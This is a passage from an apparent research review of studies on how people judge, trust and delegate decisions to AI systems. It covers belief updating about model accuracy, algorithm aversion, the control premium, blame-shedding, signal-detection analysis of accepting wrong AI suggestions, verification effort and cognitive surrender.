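For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, has little effect on what they expect in arithmetic. When people did change their minds, they did so in fairly consistent ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT correctly told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple model based only on whether the first answer was right.

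Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones did. On random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Part of this difference may be rational under Bayes' rule. If an AI gets an easy question about colours right, that is almost no evidence that it knows chemistry, but getting it wrong would be a reason to doubt that it does.

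That reasoning works for people, whose abilities tend to follow a familiar order of difficulty, but it can fail for an AI. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two AIs that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user may correctly limit the first to arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If she then gives the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it is the more capable AI.

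Whether the user is worse off depends on how serious an error would be, and Vafa and colleagues accounted for this when they compared eight language models. They scored each model by how well people's beliefs about its accuracy, as predicted by BERT, matched its answers, and gave wrong answers more weight as errors became more serious. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, while the other models scored between 0.47 and 0.53. GPT-4 had the worst score for a user who requires 99%.

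The reversal is small, since all eight scores at the 99% level lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, and they doubted them too little for every model. Even on questions that a model failed, the predicted belief that it would answer correctly was a little over 60%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones make different mistakes, but it remains difficult to guess where the mistakes are as they become rarer.

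### Expecting an AI to choose as a person would

Many decisions, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings, have no single right answer because they depend on what the person wants. Before delegating one to an AI, she needs to know how closely its choices match her own preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people could predict the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a January 2025 experiment with 300 participants. They first made nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with small sums at stake. They then predicted what the AI would choose on behalf of a human user in the same problems and one new one, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

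On average, participants expected the AI to choose much as people do. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so 10% of the time. Across the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the AI's.

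Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in the new problem, which they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. Their appetite for risk was much less closely related to that prediction. People who used AI more often did not predict its choices any better.

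A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group did, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate because people choose much like one another.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how these beliefs lead to too much delegation. The loss from an action is the square of its distance from the person's ideal. Suppose the AI always picks what suits the average person, and the user's ideal is 4 units away from that. Delegating gives her a loss of 16. If she projects half of her own taste onto the AI, she expects it to miss by 2 units, for a loss of 4. If studying the problem and choosing for herself would take time and attention equivalent to a loss of 9, she delegates and ends up 7 worse off. Someone with more unusual tastes can end up with a smaller loss, because a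 large enough mismatch leads her to choose for herself even if she underestimates it.

Improving the AI can also hurt such a user. Suppose that she loses 100 on average if she chooses without studying the problem, that her loss from delegating is the square of the AI's miss, and that she notices only half of the AI's bias. With an AI that misses by 22 units, she would lose 484 by delegating, but she expects a miss of 11 and a loss of 121, so she decides herself. With an improved AI that misses by 18, she expects a loss of only 81, so she delegates whenever the effort of studying the problem would be worse for her than that loss. She then loses 324, when deciding herself would have lost her at most 100 on average.

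He and colleagues expect future models to come closer to what people predict on average. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI will last longer, because people with different preferences make different predictions about the same AI and can't all be right.

### Algorithm aversion

The experiments so far mostly show people expecting too much of an AI, but a much-cited line of research on algorithm aversion finds the reverse. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) defines algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms that generally outperform them.

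The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. The algorithm was a statistical model that forecast better than the participants in every study. In the first study, participants played a university admissions officer who predicts how well business students will do from their test scores, work experience and other application details. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast close to the truth.

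Participants who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who might stop trusting her satnav after it picks a slow route, but would think little of making the same mistake herself.

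Some loss of confidence in the model after seeing it err would be reasonable. The instructions described it as sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts, so participants may have expected near-perfect forecasts, in which case they should lower their opinion of it under Bayes' rule. Choosing the worse forecaster after seeing both records is harder to justify. Overconfidence in their own forecasts cannot be the whole reason, because in one study the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, and people still turned away from the model after seeing it err.

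These results can be consistent with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. Their figure, half the proper rate, is an average over right and wrong answers, so people could still abandon an AI over a few mistakes if they reacted strongly to errors and hardly at all to successes.

Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation outside the laboratory, on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm's recommendation. The patients' use of the algorithm after errors showed the opposite of the predicted asymmetry. This may be because patients who dose themselves every day have far more experience of both the algorithm and their own judgment than someone who has watched 15 forecasts.

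### When learning stops too early

People can also abandon a good AI without being prejudiced against it. *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) models someone who learns about her own accuracy and the AI's at the same time. She always finds out whether her own answer was right, but she sees how the AI did only when she asks for its advice.

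In their model, she keeps one tally for herself and another for the AI, as in the loan officer's example. From each tally, she makes an optimistic estimate of accuracy, one she thinks has only a 10% chance of being too low. She subtracts 0.1 from the AI's estimate to account for the time and effort of asking, then chooses the option with the higher estimate. This optimism leads her to try an AI she knows little about.

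Kumar and colleagues model a person who starts with a belief about her own accuracy equivalent to seven right answers and four wrong, and with almost no belief about the AI's. Her optimistic estimate of herself is then about 0.81. Her estimate of the AI is close to 1, or 0.9 after subtracting the cost of advice, so she asks for advice. If the AI is right, her estimate of it stays near 1 and she asks again. If it is wrong, the estimate drops to about 0.31, or 0.21 after the cost, and she stops asking. She then no longer sees the AI's results, so only a collapse in her own performance can change her mind.

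The algorithm that Herrmann and colleagues tested would eventually lead a person who had stopped asking the AI to ask it again, but in Kumar and colleagues' version, the optimistic estimate doesn't change until she asks again.

The evidence is an experiment in which 40 students each judged 240 times which way a cloud of dots was moving. After every answer, they could ask a simulated AI for advice. The students were right 69% of the time and the AI 81% of the time, so most would have gained by asking. They asked less often as the experiment went on, though some stopped after a few trials and others asked throughout. The model reproduces this spread even though its simulated participants all start with identical beliefs, because a lucky or unlucky first answer leads them to behave differently afterwards.

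The match is only qualitative, and it depends on how weak the simulated participants' initial beliefs about the AI are. If they began as though they had already seen the AI give eight right answers and two wrong ones, a single error would leave their estimate of its accuracy at about 0.78, after a deduction for the effort of asking. A student who kept scoring 69% would typically return to the AI within about 20 trials, as her estimate of her own accuracy settled. Most people now come to an AI with some expectations, so one early error should seldom make them abandon it permanently. In the model, people can also give up on an AI that has made no early errors, if its advantage is too small to justify the effort of asking.

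Kumar and colleagues' explanation cannot explain Dietvorst and colleagues' original result, because those participants were shown all 15 of the model's forecasts and so did not miss any good ones by giving up early. The explanation fits ordinary life better, where people rarely see the answers of an AI they have stopped using.

### Misjudging one's own ability

Someone who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still delegate the wrong cases if she does not know which ones she would get wrong herself. Suppose she would sort 70 out of 100 photographs correctly, the AI sorts 80% of any batch correctly, and she delegates 30. If these are exactly the 30 she would get wrong, she and the AI together sort 94 correctly. If she picks the 30 at random, they sort 73 correctly on average. If she would have sorted half of the 30 correctly herself, the total is 79, one fewer than if she had delegated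 everything.

Delegation did little to help Fügener and colleagues' participants because they often felt sure of wrong answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a related problem, an illusion of competence that can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

People's confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. In Kumar and colleagues' dot experiment, students were right more often when they said they were confident, and they asked for advice more often when they were not. Clouds of dots that move almost at random look difficult, but a photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may not if the viewer confuses it with a breed she knows.

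Knowing something about a task also seems to help people judge how well they do it. In Erlei and colleagues' farming experiment, some participants used an AI whose forecasts for the easy crop were worse than the average person's. Those who were more accurate than the AI delegated 10% to 20% of the time, and those who were less accurate delegated about 55% of the time, so both groups had some idea of how they compared with the AI. When the AI made similar errors on the hard crop, for which nobody had a tip, participants delegated less whether or not they were more accurate than the AI.

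Feedback can also mislead people about their own accuracy. Participants forecast the hard crop's needs less accurately but more confidently when most rounds had no noise than when every round had a little. Their average error was 13.8 units, compared with 12, and they rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.1. This may be because the pattern was easier to glimpse in the noise-free rounds.

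Information alone probably won't fix poor delegation. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, participants had seen the AI's errors over 30 rounds and compared them with their own over ten. When the AI made the best possible forecasts for both crops, it missed the easy crop's needs by about 2.5 units on average, while participants missed by 8 to 9. They still delegated that crop only about half the time.

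People's stated certainty may also be a poor guide to how firmly they hold a view once an AI contradicts it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then saw a machine-learning model's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this 160 times, for a total of 60,252 pairs of estimates.

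Suppose the model is right 80% of the time for both age groups. By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is over 21 should move to 80% when the model predicts "over 21", a change of 30 points. Someone who starts at 5% should move only to about 17%. Kovach and colleagues instead found that, on average, people changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI's prediction contradicted them, and less when they had been unsure.

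A Bayesian-style model still fitted worse than two alternatives when Kovach and colleagues allowed for one possible explanation, that people who report 5% actually hold less extreme beliefs. The pattern was the same among the half of participants who knew how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation to people over and under 21.

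## Control, responsibility and other reasons besides accuracy

A loan officer who judges her own accuracy and the AI's correctly may still depart from the threshold rule, because she may care who makes the decision as well as how it turns out. She may feel that a refusal ought to come from a person, or she may dread refusing people and be glad to leave it to the AI. Let *v* be what deciding herself is worth to her apart from the result. It is positive if she wants to keep the decision and negative if she would rather be spared it. Deciding herself is then worth *qr* − *e* + *v*, so she should delegate when

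*p* > *q* − (*e* − *c* − *v*)/*r*.

The threshold was 0.6 with *r* = 10, *e* = 4, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. It rises to 0.7 if *v* is 1 and falls to 0.5 if *v* is −1. If *v* is 3, her wish to decide cancels out the effort she would save, and she should delegate only to an AI more accurate than she is.

Researchers can't infer *v* from an officer's choices alone. She may turn down a good AI because she values control or because she overestimates herself. Believing that she is right 100% of the time instead of 90% raises her threshold by exactly as much as a *v* of 1. To measure *v*, researchers have to find out what people believe before they choose.

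### What people pay to keep control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, did this with a quiz. Participants previewed 20 logic and reasoning questions for 15 seconds each, ten that they would later answer themselves and ten that a partner would answer. They estimated the chance of a right answer to each question. Then, with their estimates on the screen, they made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if they got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different one right. Everyone took the quiz whichever bets they chose, so betting on the partner saved no effort, and someone who cared only about money would always have picked the bet with the higher estimate.

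Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices. Given their stated beliefs, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control, which Owens and colleagues call the control premium.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper of the same title reports that participants placed 59.9% of their bets on themselves, but gives the same range for the premium. The premium was $0.62 to $1.19 on a $20 prize, so a partner had to be about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to succeed before the average participant would bet on the partner. A premium of that size would raise the loan officer's threshold from 0.6 to between 0.63 and 0.66.

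In the working paper, participants bet on themselves about 10 percentage points more often than they would have with accurate beliefs and no taste for control. Overconfidence, rather than the taste for control, explained two-thirds of the difference. The premium for control also varied considerably between participants. The most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would give up money to avoid control.

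People might also bet on themselves because they know so little about a stranger. To test this, the researchers told some participants the partner's confidence, his score on a practice quiz and how often other people had answered the question correctly. The premium hardly changed. The premium may well be different when the alternative is an AI instead of a human partner, although Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion.

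### Being allowed to adjust the AI

People can delegate a decision and still keep some control over it. A bank could let its loan officer overrule the AI on a few applications, or change the interest rate it proposes by about a percentage point. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether such control makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In one experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and still others could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own.

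People chose the model considerably more often when they could change its forecasts, and their results improved. They may have expected their changes to make the forecasts better, which would be a belief about *p* rather than a desire for control. But in a second experiment, the size of the permitted changes made little difference. People who wanted to correct the model's mistakes should have cared about being able to correct large ones, so Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but not necessarily greater control.

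In a third experiment, participants who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe that it forecast better than they did, which suggests that control is hard to separate completely from belief in the model's accuracy. The effect is not limited to algorithms, since people in a supplementary study also preferred to use another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

### Responsibility and blame

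Whoever decides may also have to answer for the result. Suppose that the officer's blame for an error is 20 if she made the decision herself, but 10 if the AI made it. Deciding herself is worth 9 − 2 − 4 = 3, and delegating is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 1, so she does better by delegating when *p* is above 0.7. This threshold would be 0.8 if the blame were 20 either way. If her manager thought it negligent to leave loans to a machine, and her blame for the AI's errors were 30, the threshold would be 0.85.

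Evidence on how others judge people who delegate to machines is mixed. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) cite one study in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if the decision had been delegated to a machine rather than a person. In another study they cite, observers rewarded people less for choosing a machine as their delegate. They also cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome is good.

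People who object to machines making moral decisions often would not have to make those decisions themselves. Hüholt and Szech gave participants a moral decision to make, between two donations that the researchers would make on their behalf. One gave $5 to buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other gave $7 to provide vitamin A for seven children. Participants could choose themselves or delegate the choice without ever learning which donation went ahead. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant. The researchers carried out about one in ten of the decisions.

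In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. In every condition, most people made the decision themselves, but those who found the decision very difficult delegated much more often than those who found it very easy (41% compared with 17% in the second experiment).

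The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so its choices were modelled on those of the human alternative. Participants did not know this or anything else about the AI.

Hüholt and Szech think people used the AI to shed responsibility and persuaded themselves it was competent in order to justify doing so. Their main evidence comes from the second experiment, in which the donation was real for some participants and hypothetical for others. The table shows how many delegated.

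| Delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was not (2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases. However, the difference of 0.18 is small, and participants gave the ratings after choosing. They may have been justifying their choice, in which case their higher opinion of AI did not cause them to delegate.

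The reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit this account less well. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. Most of the AI's lead came instead from people who thought it would make a better decision, a reason given by 30 of those who delegated to the AI and only one of those who delegated to a person. Hüholt and Szech treat this reason as a convenient excuse, but participants may have sincerely believed it on little evidence.

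### People who pass decisions on

Some people habitually leave decisions to others, which psychologists call buckpassing. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this habit in 810 volunteers using a questionnaire with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." The volunteers then judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. For each one, they could click to see an answer that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT, and click again for an explanation. Four of the ten answers were wrong.

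Volunteers with high buckpassing scores looked at the AI's answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those with low scores. The link weakened slightly, to just short of conventional statistical significance, when the analysis controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations they opened, and 20% of them said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers. The experiment does not establish that high scorers were more likely to accept a wrong answer after seeing it.

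The questionnaire is a weak predictor of who will consult an AI. Buckpassing and two other decision styles together explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people looked at the AI's answer, while other differences between people, and between the statements, explained about 46%. *Delegating or Doing?* similarly found that, for delegation itself, differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. It did not measure any trait that might explain those differences.

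Mei and colleagues also gave volunteers a button for adopting the AI's decision directly. The volunteers agreed with 83% of the AI's answers they looked at, but hardly anyone pressed the button. They clicked "fact" or "myth" themselves instead. The layout may have confused them, or they may have wanted to make the final decision themselves.

### Which tasks people would hand over

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors that might determine which tasks people are willing to delegate. They correspond roughly to terms in the threshold rule. Trust covers the AI's ability and whether it shares the person's values, so it resembles *p*. Difficulty includes the effort *e* and the person's confidence in *q*. Risk includes the penalty for errors. Motivation, meaning how much someone enjoys or values doing the task, is close to *v*.

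In one survey, Americans gave about 1,000 ratings of 100 tasks, choosing whether to do the task alone, lead with the AI's help, let the AI lead, or automate it fully. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the AI's ability, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. The correlations with risk and motivation were weak, and none remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

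Motivation does seem to matter for particular tasks. People wanted much less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories to their child than in scheduling a business meeting (1.8 against 3.0 on a four-point scale), although they thought the AI was almost as capable of reading the stories as of scheduling the meeting. They rated reading the stories as far more enjoyable and meaningful. However, only five people rated each task.

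A larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), found a small effect of this kind. In it, 289 American adults each rated nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. On a five-point scale, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI, and 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling. Lubars and Tan could easily have missed an effect as small as the second. Privacy worries and a task's importance to the person's identity had no clear effect once the analysis included trust and the other factors.

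The two surveys differ more on full automation. None of Lubars and Tan's 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents gave the AI the entire task in 15% of answers and no part of it in 16%. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI and asked them to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, so the difference need not mean that attitudes changed in seven years. Even on that assumption, respondents gave the AI no part in 32% of answers about mental health and emotional support, compared with 10% for travel.

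People also want to delegate some parts of a task but not others. One respondent wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any, and so was willing to delegate the search but not the decision.

### What people say and what they do

Survey answers may be a poor guide to behaviour because they have no consequences. Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment presented the same choice with hypothetical and real money. The AI's lead over a human delegate was about 5 percentage points when the money was hypothetical and about 14 when it was real.

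*Delegating or Doing?* recorded only behaviour. Students carried out 16 small jobs in a website's administration system, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the 73 students had an assistant running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and on average they sent it fewer than 0.4 messages per job. By contrast, Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an AI to do at least a little of the task in 84% of their answers.

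The students' behaviour may not reflect a wish for control. The assistant reduced clicking but saved no measurable time, and the jobs were simple enough for students to do themselves. When *q* is near 1 and delegating saves little effort, the threshold rule predicts little delegation even if *v* is zero.

The researchers expected students to keep the riskier operations for themselves, but found no clear sign that they did. Students sent 0.39 messages per job for deletions, 0.39 for lookups and 0.25 for updates, and these differences could be due to chance. The researchers call the result inconclusive because students may have delegated deletions just as often but with more care. The system was also built for the experiment, so a mistaken deletion did no real damage.

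### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

When a decision depends on personal values, an AI can agree with someone's conclusion but not their reasons, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested which kind of agreement people prefer. In the study, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

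One advisor recommended the party to someone who values caring for friends above achievement, because being there shows care. Another also recommended it, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that agreed with them on both and 29% for the one that agreed only on the decision. People may want advice to show them an alternative they could accept for their own reasons. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have liked the most popular advisor because it recommended what they would have done anyway.

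The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. These choices were hypothetical, and participants could not see what the advisors would do. Participants could also refuse all three advisors. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message for them to review, and 38% about who should act for them. The consulting and acting questions covered the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% comes from the authority given to the AI, not the kind of task.

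An advisor's decision should matter most when it will take effect without review. Under the threshold rule, an AI that reaches the wrong decision has failed even if its reasons were right. Yet among participants who would let an advisor act, the three advisors were about equally popular, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference for one of them.

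## How people reject, or fail to reject, wrong suggestions

A loan officer may know that her AI is right 77% of the time and still not know whether it is right about the restaurant she is assessing. If she reviews its suggestions, she can improve on the AI only by correcting wrong ones, and she does worse whenever she overrules a right one.

### Discrimination and response bias

The officer may be unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or she may accept too many or too few of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, measures these two faults separately.

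The model covers cases where the AI contradicts the officer's own answer. Her hit rate, *H*, is how often she adopts the AI's answer when it is right, and her false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often she adopts it when it is wrong. Suggestions vary in how plausible they seem to her, and she adopts every one above some cut-off. Right suggestions seem more plausible on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The model assumes that plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width in each group.

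Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An officer who adopts 84% of the right suggestions and 16% of the wrong ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. If *d′* is 0, she adopts wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. She tends to reject suggestions if *c* is positive and to accept them if it is negative.

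If *q* is her own accuracy and *p* is the AI's, her final accuracy is

*qp* + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*pH*.

The first term covers cases where she and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where she is right and rejects a wrong suggestion, and the third covers cases where she is wrong and adopts a right one. The formula assumes that the decision has two options, she and the AI err independently, and she never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

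### How often people change their answer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In four of the datasets, doctors judged skin lesions or growths in the colon. In the others, people judged whether videos were deepfakes, headlines were true, hotel reviews were genuine, beer and book reviews were favourable, or offenders would be rearrested. The AIs were mostly classifiers that gave a label or a probability. Only the headline study used a chatbot model, ChatGPT 3.5.

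The AI was right in 77% of cases. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases while disagreeing with the person, and wrong in 13%. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

People rejected 80% of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected 66% of the right ones, so the 80% is not good evidence that they were vigilant. Overall, they kept their own answer in about 71% of disagreements, although the AI was right in about 62% of them.

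With *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.20, discrimination is about 0.43 and response bias is about 0.63 towards rejecting. Suppose that the loan officer has these rates, is right 70% of the time by herself and uses an AI that is right 77% of the time. Her final accuracy is

0.539 + 0.129 + 0.079 ≈ 0.75.

The AI has helped her, but it would have done slightly better without her.

She could improve by accepting more suggestions. If she were no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, then at the best cut-off she would adopt about 85% of the right opposing suggestions and 73% of the wrong ones. Her final accuracy would be 0.78, only one percentage point better than the AI alone. If she could tell them apart perfectly, it would be 0.93, so most of the possible gain depends on this ability.

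Whether response bias or poor discrimination matters more depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done much better just by accepting more of its suggestions. For the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's response bias was already close to neutral, and only much better discrimination would have helped. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers, and found no consistent improvement in discrimination.

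The average acceptance rates probably understate somewhat how often people switched to the AI's answer. In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues could observe each change of mind. In the other four, they had to infer the rate by comparing separate groups. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case and only 30% of aided people do, the inferred acceptance rate is a quarter. When nobody in the unaided group disagreed, or when the calculation gave an impossible result such as more than 100%, they counted the rate as zero. Leaving those cases out would have given higher averages.

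### A second person as tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which no one has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

If both people have accuracy *q* and everyone errs independently, the method's accuracy is

*qp* + *q*(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *q*)*pq*.

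For the loan office, that is about 0.81, compared with 0.75 when one officer reviews the AI's suggestions. The advantage is smaller in practice because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the loan office would reach about 0.78.

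Berger and colleagues tested the method by combining decisions that people had already made without AI help. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The least accurate people gained the most, 8 points, compared with about 2 for the most accurate. Against AI advice with explanations, the method did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all on the hotel reviews, where a second person was little more accurate than chance.

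The drawback is that a second person has to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital might reserve its senior doctors for this role. However, the people who broke ties in these calculations did not know they were doing so, and a senior doctor who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree may judge the case differently.

The signal detection model correctly identified the better method in 37 of 41 comparisons. This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers estimated the model's inputs from the same data. The result mainly shows that the formula's simplifying assumptions cause little error.

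### Checking as a choice with costs

So far we have treated discrimination as a fixed ability, but the officer can often improve it by checking, for example by recalculating an applicant's income from bank statements. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how much effort, *s*, to put into verification. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, but each extra unit catches fewer than the last. When the worker catches an error, she redoes the task herself.

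Let *b* be her benefit from success, *L* her loss from failure and *C* her cost of doing the task. If checking with effort *s* catches a share *φ*(*s*) of the AI's errors and costs *v*(*s*), the net gain from checking is

(1 − *p*) × [(*b* + *L*)*q* − *C*] × *φ*(*s*) − *v*(*s*).

The factor 1 − *p* is how often the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to find, but checking takes as much effort as before. A worker who weighs the benefit of checking against the effort will therefore check less.

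Huang and colleagues' default values include *b* = 8, *L* = 6 and *q* = 0.75. Suppose also that doing the task lowers her payoff by 2.5, using the AI does not lower it, and checking with effort *s* lowers it by *s* and catches a share 2*s*/(1 + 2*s*) of the errors. Catching an error is then worth 8 to her, and her best choices are as follows.

| AI accuracy | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Errors missed per 100 tasks |
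|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 15 |
| 85% | 0.27 | 35% | 10 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI's errors fall by more than half, from 35 to 15 per 100 tasks, but the errors the worker fails to catch fall by only a third. She stops checking when the AI reaches about 94% accuracy. She knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so explaining this behaviour doesn't require laziness or misplaced trust.

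In this example, the harm from less checking never outweighs the benefit of a better AI. But a better AI can make results worse if it leads someone to stop doing the work herself. By the threshold rule, a worker with the same payoffs who cannot spot the AI's errors delegates once the AI is right more than 57% of the time, because delegating saves her effort. If the AI improves from 55% to 60%, she delegates, and the task's success rate drops from 75% to 60%.

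Her employer may mind this more than she does. In Huang and colleagues' default case, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The two workers are equally good at doing the task by hand, and each is then worth 6.75 to the employer. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, that value rises to about 8.5 for the worker who checks well and falls to 4.9 for the one who cannot check.

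*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud as they completed a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less of the test as a result. Because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, the study cannot show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

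The model also leaves out the harm from rejecting right suggestions, which matters in Berger and colleagues' data. Its worker sometimes misses an error but never mistakes a right output for a wrong one, whereas people often overrule right suggestions.

### Cognitive surrender

Other recent experiments seem to contradict the 80% rejection rate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people followed about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. They call this cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person still does the reasoning but uses a tool for part of the work, such as a calculator for one step of a problem.

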